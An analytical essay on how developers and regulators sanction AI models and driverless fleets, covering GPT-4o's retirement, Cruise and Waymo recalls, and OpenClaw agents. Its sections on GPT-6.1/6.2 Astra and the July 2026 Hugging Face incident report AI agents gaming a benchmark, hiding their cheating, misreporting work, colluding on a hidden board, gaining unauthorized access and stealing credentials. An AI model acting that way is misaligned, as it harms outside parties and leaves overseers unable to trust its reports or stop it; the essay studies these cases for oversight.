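In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that people had used for days. In August, just after launching GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o itself, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. Some users were furious. TechBriefly (2026), which misprints the year as 2024, reports that OpenAI quickly restored access for paying customers and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

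Some subscribers who wanted the model back told the company that they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, according to OpenAI's later retirement notice (OpenAI, 2026). Others missed GPT-4o's warm conversational style. That warmth was different from April's sycophancy, but the two are similar enough to be a problem for anyone overseeing a model. Training that rewards user approval tends to produce models that people like and resist losing, so a model could become harder to withdraw without ever aiming to.

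On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. By then, according to a company figure quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the vast majority of usage had moved to the newer GPT-5.2.

That percentage can make the remaining group sound smaller than it was. As a rough guide, 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be half a million people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so the share among those who could choose it was probably higher. Another protest used the hashtag #keep4o, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* links it to worries about accessibility.

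This time OpenAI didn't give way. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* confirms that it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model until April 3 in Custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots they set up inside ChatGPT. Institutions that depend on a model can be harder to move to a new one than individuals.

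| Date | What OpenAI did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2025 | Began rolling back the latest GPT-4o update | Earlier version restored in about 24 hours |
| August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched | Protests, then a quick return for paying users |
| February 13, 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Protests, but no return; some organizations kept it until April 3 |

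OpenAI had the same technical control over ChatGPT each time, but the strength of people's objections and how much the company cared about them varied. In the earlier formula, reach (c) stayed at 100% within ChatGPT, while the chance that OpenAI would use its control (q) depended on how customers reacted.

In August OpenAI was simplifying its product line rather than responding to a deviation, so it lost little by giving in to the protests. It might have held firm if GPT-4o had been doing serious harm. But the protests might have been just as loud, because users who have had only pleasant conversations with a model have little personal reason to think it is dangerous. OpenAI would have had to persuade or overrule them.

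Waiting made the final removal easier because most people moved to newer models by themselves in the six months between August and February. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can't wait like this, since the model would go on doing harm while its users got used to the alternatives.

The retirement was also only partial, because OpenAI left GPT-4o available through its API, where copies continued to respond. Some attached users can also carry a chatbot's persona over to a different model without access to the old weights.

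### A model cancelled before release

People outside the company can't become attached to a model they never use. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. The timing was inconvenient for OpenAI, whose annual developer conference began the next day, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

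Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. One was deception, as the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

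GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, which may be connected to its regression on safety. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, notes that the model had reportedly become less lazy, and quotes Jain on how hard it is to keep a model within its instructions while getting it to persist through obstacles. As with the GPT-4o update, an improvement in one respect seems to have come with a fault in another, but this time OpenAI found the fault in testing before the public did.

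Both regressions would have made the model harder to sanction after release. An agent that misreports its actions is harder to catch, and one that uses outside services without permission is more likely to leave files or accounts on computers that OpenAI doesn't control. OpenAI's single decision to cancel the release kept every future copy away from customers and left nothing to clean up on their machines.

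Complete reach was easy to achieve because no agents had been deployed. OpenAI didn't have to find misbehaving copies among millions of well-behaved ones, or cut off a service that hospitals or businesses relied on. The cancellation is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a more capable model for safety, but it doesn't show how well OpenAI would cope with that model in use. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop the copies inside the company, where the testing takes place. Jain acknowledged this risk when she said that OpenAI wants its model development to be safe in the company as well as after release (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

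Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3. A newer model soon followed, and OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the report's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as people intend, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier, though it may have been less severe.

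GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. Developers rely on tests to stop a bad model before release, and OpenAI's tests had already missed an obvious fault in GPT-4o. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its developer may release it based on results that don't hold once customers use it.

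## Taking a whole fleet of driverless cars off the road

ChatGPT's copies run in data centers, but every driverless taxi carries its own copy of the driving software. These taxis also allow an unusually direct comparison with people, because one software driver does work that would otherwise take thousands of separately licensed human drivers. How easily a fleet can be stopped helps show whether spreading copies over many moving machines protects them from collective sanctions.

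### The Cruise suspension

On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the taxi braked hard but ran the pedestrian over before stopping. It then tried to pull over and moved about 20 feet with the pedestrian still underneath.

The next day Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and didn't mention that the taxi had moved again. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found out from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit to run a commercial service, because the cars weren't safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing, with no set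 time limit, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The state's utilities commission quickly suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers too, KQED reported in *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

California's authority covered only the state, but Cruise controlled its cars nationwide and paused driverless operations across the US. In November it recalled its collision software, and a recall of this kind usually means changing the software rather than taking the cars to a garage. The filing with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), covers 950 vehicles and lists 100% of them as having the defect. Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors on May 14, 2024, more than six months after the suspension, according to its *Equipment Recall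 Report* (2024).

If the 950 cars had been ordinary taxis, the DMV would have had grounds to suspend only one license, that of the driver who ran somebody over. To suspend all 950, it would have had to notify each driver, find each one separately at fault and offer each a hearing. The DMV promised Cruise a hearing within 21 days of a request. Holding 950 hearings in that time would take 11 officials, each hearing six cases a day for about 15 working days. Most of the cases would also fail, because the other 949 drivers would have done nothing wrong. The comparison is rough, because some of the 950 cars were probably outside California.

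The DMV needed only one safety finding because the other cars ran the same software. It inferred from how one taxi moved after a crash that Cruise's vehicles in general might not respond safely to such incidents. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If a taxi drives 50,000 miles a year, it would take 200 to 2,000 years on average to have such a collision, so waiting for more evidence from each car would have been impractical. A fleet of 950 would have one every two and a half months to two years.

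The suspension depended on Cruise's cooperation. The order allowed police to impound any car that kept operating, but they would have had to tow the cars one at a time. If Cruise had defied the order, a few hundred cars might have been more than the police could handle. The DMV also relied on Cruise for evidence. The taxi's cameras had recorded the whole incident, but the DMV didn't have the full video until eleven days later.

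### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a less dramatic fault in 2025. Its software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new version, dated August 20, changed how it predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. As with the GPT-4o update, the fault came from a combination of features.

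NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of what happened next. The first known incident was on September 22. Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17. It filed the formal recall on December 10. Waymo knew of no collisions resulting from the fault, but it knew of 12 police citations, all between September 25 and November 14.

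A carmaker that has sold its cars must normally find the owners and persuade them to have the cars fixed. Waymo owned every car, so it had nobody to persuade. A collective sanction can therefore work on a large number of machines if one owner can update them all, though it might fail if each machine had a different owner who could refuse.

But the fix did not work the first time. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The district wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure its cars would obey the law, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining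 further incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months after every car had received the update.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had been adequate. Austin's schools documented 19 violations and Atlanta's documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The article doesn't divide those totals into before and after the fix, but NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Its later changes may have worked better, but violations that nobody noticed wouldn't have led to citations.

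It can be hard to tell whether a fix for a rare fault has worked. In October 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so twelve citations in about seven weeks come to roughly one every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about a one-in-five chance of a week without a citation even if the update had done nothing.

### The recalls of 2026

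Waymo made four more recalls in 2026 as its fleet grew.

| Fault | Cars | What Waymo changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Restricted where and when its cars drove, April 20 | Waymo was still developing a final fix in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Limited freeway driving, then updated the software, June 16–29 | More incidents in October and November |
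| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Stopped freeway service in November | No final fix by November 30 |
| Not staying stopped for police directing traffic | 4,488 | Updated the software by November 6 | Too recent to judge |

The flood case was the fastest. On April 20, an unoccupied car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted its whole fleet of 3,791 cars the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from roads with a high risk of flooding. It didn't need to fully understand the fault or write new driving software first.

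According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and had updated the software on every car by June 29. The update was meant to help the cars recognize construction zones better and give those zones more priority over other hazards.

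Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed lanes. On November 6, Waymo made another update to keep its cars away from such lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into closed lanes. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company also stopped freeway service in its other markets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November. Waymo says none of these 11 incidents caused a collision or injury.

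The product qc in the earlier formula measures how likely a sanction is to reach an offender, but not how well the sanction works. If e is the share of misconduct that the sanction removes from the copies it reaches, the expected reduction is q × c × e. For example, if Waymo is certain to install an update on every car but the update prevents only 40% of violations, q and c are both 1, e is 0.4, and 60% of violations will still happen.

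A halt is more reliable than a correction, because a parked car can't pass a school bus, so e is 1 while the halt lasts. An owner that isn't sure its fix works can therefore keep the cars off the road, or off one kind of road, until it has better evidence. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25, and the incidents that autumn suggest this was too soon.

Retraining people would give more mixed results. If a city sent 3,067 taxi drivers on a course about school buses, only some would improve, and the police could concentrate on the rest. When a software fix is incomplete, every car still has the remaining fault, so there are no fixed cars to leave on the road. Waymo can keep issuing fixes, though, and each one reaches the whole fleet.

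### When every car fails together

The main disadvantage of a shared driver is that many cars can fail at the same moment for the same reason. When a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the cars couldn't operate without working signals, and that Waymo had to take them off the road. Human drivers also handle dark traffic lights badly, but they don't all stop at once.

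Human drivers and driverless cars can fail equally often on average, even if the driverless cars all fail together. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a 1% chance of stalling on any given day, independently. About 10 stall on a typical day, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 cars share one AI driver, which has a 1% chance of failing everywhere on any given day. The average is still 10 per day, but on 99 days out of 100 no cars stall, and on the remaining day all 1,000 block the streets. Ten stalled cars barely disrupt a city, but 1,000 may delay ambulances.

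Such a failure could also overwhelm the company that has to fix it. Waymo has remote staff who can help a car in difficulty. But if each stalled car needed a person's attention, a team large enough for ordinary days would fall far behind when hundreds stalled within a few minutes. The company could avoid this only if a single instruction would get all the cars moving again, or at least out of the way.

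Halting the fleet does similar harm, because it leaves no unaffected cars to carry on the service. When California suspended Cruise in 2023, San Francisco still had Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo has since become the only company with a permit to deploy driverless cars in the state, and it was making over a million passenger trips a month there by September 2025, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. A complete suspension would now end driverless taxi service throughout California. In the terms used earlier, k has risen, so a regulator that takes k into account should tolerate more misconduct before ordering a complete suspension.

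A suspension could even make the roads more dangerous. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that is right, Waymo's cars would have 18 such crashes over a distance in which people would have 100. If human drivers took over every trip, a suspension would reduce injuries only if a new fault was causing more than 82 extra injury-causing crashes over that distance. Waymo has an interest in reporting a favorable figure, and an average over all driving may not apply to construction zones, where workers are on foot.

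Narrower measures avoid much of this disruption. In November 2026 California removed Waymo's cars from freeways but let them stay on other streets, so most of the service presumably continued. Officials can also respond to a public safety problem by closing an area to driverless cars and requiring those already inside to leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A fault that appears only in certain places can therefore justify sanctioning every car without stopping any of them completely.

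Shared faults only partly offset the ease of sanctioning, and how much they do depends on whether the fault appears in one car at a time or in many at once. The school bus and flood faults showed up in one car at a time, so Waymo could learn from early incidents and change the whole fleet before most of its cars met the same situation. In those cases the shared driver was mostly an advantage, even if the first correction was incomplete. In a power cut, every car in the affected area meets the same situation at once. Even a perfect update the next morning would come too late for the streets already blocked, though it would help in the next power cut.

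An owner who can update every car can also spread a fault through the fleet. Waymo's August 2025 release, which contained the school bus fault, had reached most of its cars by mid-September. Releasing updates in stages limits this danger, because some cars keep the older version while the company watches the newer one, but it also delays corrections. Waymo released its school bus fix over 12 days, during which some of its cars were still running the faulty software.

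## The OpenAI agents that acted together in July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models planned misconduct together, unlike Waymo's cars, which can all make the same mistake but don't coordinate it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a security test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 ended up sharing a message board, and about 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the process, agents found unauthorized ways to reach one another and the internet, and some tampered with the records of their own work.

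OpenAI ran all the agents itself, so it could have stopped every one of them without working out which were guilty. In that respect the case differs from enforcement swamping, which it resembles in having hundreds of offenders and a few staff on call to deal with them. OpenAI stopped all the agents 22 days after its staff first investigated an alert about the test.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on August 26: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI models. For the METR report, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation covered events only up to July 13, so the account of OpenAI's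 response after that date is the company's own.

### A test with impossible tasks

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some of those are probably impossible. To measure its models' full hacking ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have and let many agents work for days.

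Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

This affects whether it is fair to stop every copy. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them, so most of the copies had done nothing wrong. But many of those probably had easier tasks or less time. Because they had the same weights, they might well have acted the same way if given a harder task.

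### Three weeks of warnings

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some unauthorized internet access |
| June 27 | Staff traced a security alert to the test but judged that the run need not stop |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI took the affected service offline, revoked agents' credentials and rebuilt the service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests |
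| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and began stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI began wider containment and linked its agents to the intrusion |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shut down the main model involved and its relatives |

The staff who looked into the June 27 alert saw that agents on the test were using an internal service as a message board. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why they let the run continue, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. One possible explanation is that OpenAI expects agents on a hacking test to behave like hackers, so the alert may have looked like a normal part of the test.

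By July 5 the agents' heavy activity had crashed the service. OpenAI responded more firmly, but it repaired the service and left the models alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response didn't know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen it in use in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* reports that the company at first regarded even the Hugging Face intrusion as mainly a security problem, and only later as a result of how its models tried to solve hard tasks. A security team that finds a hole normally closes it, and has little reason to withdraw the software that found it unless the team thinks the software will look for another.

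Hugging Face knew about the intrusion for a week before the two companies traced it to OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had the power to stop. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16, but it could protect only its own systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its data. The companies identified the link on July 20, when OpenAI found stolen credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

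### Ending individual runs

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but it thinks some outside process ended the runs. This probably wasn't a deliberate sanction, because OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the intrusion. Activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply, which gives some idea of what ending runs can do, although METR thinks the agents' failure to find what they were looking for also contributed. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out the next day.

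The board and everything the stopped agents had posted on it remained after those runs ended. METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after July 13 and adopted working methods the first wave had developed.

Agents also passed on their work deliberately. The agent that founded the main board was running short of computing budget by the morning of July 9, when a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared. The founder posted its notes for the new agent, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. OpenAI would have achieved very little by ending the founder's run that afternoon.

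A developer that ends runs but keeps starting new ones from the same weights replaces the offenders it removes. OpenAI started more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of these agents found the board. By then newcomers needed little persuasion. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

### Wiping the message board

When OpenAI rebuilt the service on July 6, it erased all the messages that agents had left there. The erasure was a side effect of the repair, not an attempt to break up the group. OpenAI restarted the tests the next day with the research model's weights unchanged. By 17:00 UTC on July 8, about 20 hours after the earliest runs in METR's data began, agents were exchanging messages again. That evening an agent apparently unaware of these exchanges started a separate board, which became the main one.

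The wipe deleted all of the shared notes but didn't change the model's weights. The new agents couldn't have remembered the old board, because its messages were gone and each run starts without memories of earlier runs. However, OpenAI says it trained the model behind the new board while the old board existed. It also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply in one of that model's training runs. OpenAI believes that training reinforced this behavior.

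This is suggestive evidence that the habit was in the weights, where wiping a message store can't remove it, but it is far from conclusive because the agents' circumstances hadn't changed much either. They still had impossible tasks, large budgets and access to a shared service. Agents had invented the first board in May without an earlier one to learn from, and METR mentions reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. The founder of the main July board also noticed that it could leave entries in the service about seven hours before it used them as messages, which doesn't look like a strong habit. METR didn't investigate the training, so OpenAI is the only source for that part of the evidence.

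A better test would be to give the same tasks and shared service to a version of the model from before May. If that version built a board just as quickly, the situation would be the main cause, and replacing the model would help little. If it didn't, a rollback to that version might have been enough.

After the incident, OpenAI found that how often a model attacked its infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and software. A habit in the weights may therefore appear only under certain conditions, so a developer that isn't ready to withdraw a model can try changing those conditions first.

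### Withdrawing the model

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate. METR attributes the other 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. Withdrawing the research model would therefore have stopped about 665 of the 700 agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol agents were themselves capable of harm. They ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data to a public page. But they relied partly on methods and credentials that other agents had already discovered, so they would have had far fewer of these to use if OpenAI had withdrawn the research model before July 11.

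OpenAI withdrew the research model in stages after the intrusion. By July 23, according to its technical report, it had shut down work involving the model's family and locked away the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. In an update dated July 28, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The next day it shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use. Even a company that runs all its own models needs an accurate list of them to reach every copy.

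OpenAI had little to lose by withdrawing the research model, since only a small number of its staff used it and the company had never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol had paying customers, and OpenAI kept it in service. There was a reasonable case for this, because the versions that customers use have the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. But the difference in treatment also fits the earlier cost calculation, in which a developer tolerates more misconduct from a model that is expensive to withdraw.

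Restricting the research model also hampered the investigation, because METR couldn't question it or run experiments on it. METR had to analyze the enormous transcripts largely with GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out deliberate deception. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". A developer could avoid some of these problems by keeping a withdrawn model available to investigators in a sealed environment.

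### Credentials that outlasted the agents

Shutting down a model doesn't revoke stolen credentials. On July 19, agents running on a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal service. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind the Hugging Face attack on July 13, the key material would still have been there.

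OpenAI had to clean up, piece by piece, what the agents had left behind. It removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and started rebuilding the affected computer cluster. It also had to deal with files they had placed on an outside company's service. Hugging Face had to replace its own stolen credentials because OpenAI could not cancel them.

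This piecemeal work can overwhelm an authority even after a single decision has stopped all the agents. It is also a reason to act early, because the longer an agent runs, the more it can leave in places its developer doesn't control.

### Agents that gave up their own task

Some of these agents voluntarily put their runs at risk, so the threat of ending a run may not always be a severe penalty for an agent trying to complete a task. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its task's answer in a forbidden way, because they expected it to fail whatever it did next. Coordinating agents had recruiters find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that might end their runs but would teach the group something. METR quotes one agent that still had a large budget and hesitated before writing, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another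 agent's transcript ends right after its experiment, and the others warned one another not to repeat the experiment.

An agent that already expects to fail loses almost nothing when its run ends, so punishment would hardly deter it, even if punishment were certain. The agents' situation resembles a case that Arbel and colleagues imagine, in which twins are both satisfied if either one succeeds, so punishing only one has no effect.

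Most agents had more ordinary motives. METR's automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in how the test was scored or in access to the scorer, while only 21 mentioned helping the others or strengthening the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't check the classifications in detail. One agent abandoned an experiment meant to help the group because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Individual penalties might have influenced agents like that one, but they would have had little effect on the volunteers.

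The agents did respond to one penalty they expected, but they responded by trying to hide their cheating. Within hours of the main board's founding, they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes for their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would disqualify any agent that had cheated. Instead of submitting the codes, they spent days looking for ways to disguise how they had got them, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were hoping for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer never made this check, but the expectation of disqualification had helped turn a small deviation into a much larger one.

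The group also had some authority over its members. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognized that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorized, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This authority sometimes restrained agents too. When one proposed emailing a real person to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea and the first complied. An overseer who had known about the board might have been able to post a veto there as well, although agents sometimes ignored each other's instructions.

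### A switch that OpenAI was slow to use

A large group can be easier to notice, and the agents' numbers did give them away once, when their activity crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning might have caught them sooner, but it wasn't running on this test, so it missed all 1,200 for the same reason. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company had already studied the incident and knew what to look for.

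No agent informed on the others, whereas a human conspiracy of 1,200 people would probably have included an informant. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it. A few agents refused to join the attack but didn't report it either. A clearly signposted way to contact staff might have changed this, at least for the agents that already had doubts.

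OpenAI nevertheless had evidence in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. It was slow to recognize that the models themselves were the problem, which delayed its decision to stop them. In the earlier formula, the switch's reach (c) was close to 1 because OpenAI ran all the agents, but the chance that it would use the switch (q) was close to zero until July 19. If OpenAI had stopped the run on June 27 and kept the models off the test until its staff understood the message board, it would probably have prevented the intrusion two weeks later.

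On July 19, the alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI was still able to stop these agents, but agents with that kind of access might eventually be able to interfere with a shutdown.

OpenAI now gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause a test. If that limit had applied to this alert, staff would have had to pause the test by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. But they might not have known which runs to pause, because OpenAI connected the alert to the test only later. The company is now building tools that would let staff halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once, and would stop the runs automatically if nobody answered an alert.

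## Agents that keep their own memory on their owners' machines

OpenAI could stop its test agents in July 2026 because it ran both their models and the computers they worked on. With OpenClaw, an open-source program that spread quickly in early 2026, people run a personal AI agent from their own computer and rent the model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The company can stop the model, but the owner keeps the agent's memory and can connect it to a different model.

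### How an OpenClaw agent works

An OpenClaw agent consists of a program on the owner's computer, a folder of files, and a model on a provider's servers. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md contains the agent's operating instructions and explains how it should use its memory, while SOUL.md sets its persona, tone and boundaries. Both are ordinary text files that the owner can edit.

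Suppose the owner asks the agent to get a refund for a late parcel. The program sends this request to the provider with the instructions, the persona and the agent's notes. The model replies with an action, such as writing an email to the shop. The program carries it out on the owner's computer, reports the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the job is done. The agent can then save a note about what worked. The next day, a new copy of the model that has never dealt with the shop can read the note and continue.

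Over time these files can make an agent quite different from a new one running on the same weights. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, Bau Lab's guide to the agents it runs, describes them installing tools they need, fixing bugs and writing down what they learn.

The files are sometimes stored outside the owner's home. Bau Lab ran its agents on virtual machines rented from a cloud company, Fly.io. A Datawhale tutorial recommends backing up the agent's files daily to a private online repository. Anyone who wanted to erase such an agent's memory would have to delete the backup as well as the folder on the laptop.

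### The inflated numbers on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where such agents could post, listed more than 1.6 million registered agents by February 5, 2026, far more than the evidence supports. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, inspected its database and found only about 17,000 human owners, according to Fortune (2026).

The Daily Wire reports that Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, registered about 500,000 of the accounts himself and found that anyone could create millions with a simple loop. Excluding his accounts from the total of 1.5 million leaves about 59 per owner. Many of the remaining accounts may never have been working agents. Nagli wrote that the site couldn't check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, and that it was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026). Moltbook is therefore evidence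 that thousands of people were experimenting with such agents, but we can't tell from it how many agents they ran.

For sanctions, the number of owners matters more than the number of agents. A provider that closes one person's account stops every agent that person runs on its model, whether there is one or 59. But an authority that had to inspect each owner's files would still face enforcement swamping. Checking 17,000 owners at 100 a day would take 170 working days.

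Moltbook also shows how hard it can be to identify an offender. Nagli gained access that would have let him pose as any agent on the site and edit existing posts. If a post described a plan for fraud, an overseer couldn't have been sure whether an agent, its owner or an intruder had written it. Even if an agent had written it, the post might not reveal which provider's model the agent was using, so the overseer might not know which company to ask for help.

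### When a provider cuts off access

If a provider stops serving its model to OpenClaw users, every agent that relies on that model stops at once, even though the agents are spread over thousands of homes. Similarly, Waymo's software was recalled even though it was spread over thousands of cars. But Waymo owned the cars, whereas each OpenClaw owner can connect another provider's model and let the agent continue from its notes. If the provider doesn't explain why it has cut off access, an owner may think the service has broken down and switch for convenience, without meaning to evade a sanction.

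The closest real example came on April 4, 2026, when Anthropic stopped letting people use their Claude Pro and Max subscription allowances to run OpenClaw. They could still use Claude with it if they paid separately. The change had nothing to do with misconduct. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, that such tools "put an outsized strain on our systems". The company planned to extend the rule to all outside tools of this kind within weeks.

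The Next Web (2026) reports that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. At the top of that range, a $20 monthly bill would become $1,000. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

Owners had several ways to keep their agents running. According to a guide by Virtual Uncle (2026), Anthropic offered a credit worth one month's subscription and up to 30% off usage bought in advance. Owners could also pay Anthropic for each request through its API, or switch to plans from OpenAI, Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax or Z.AI. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, an OpenAI employee publicly endorsed using his company's subscriptions to run these agents. The guide only lists owners' options and has no figures on how many switched.

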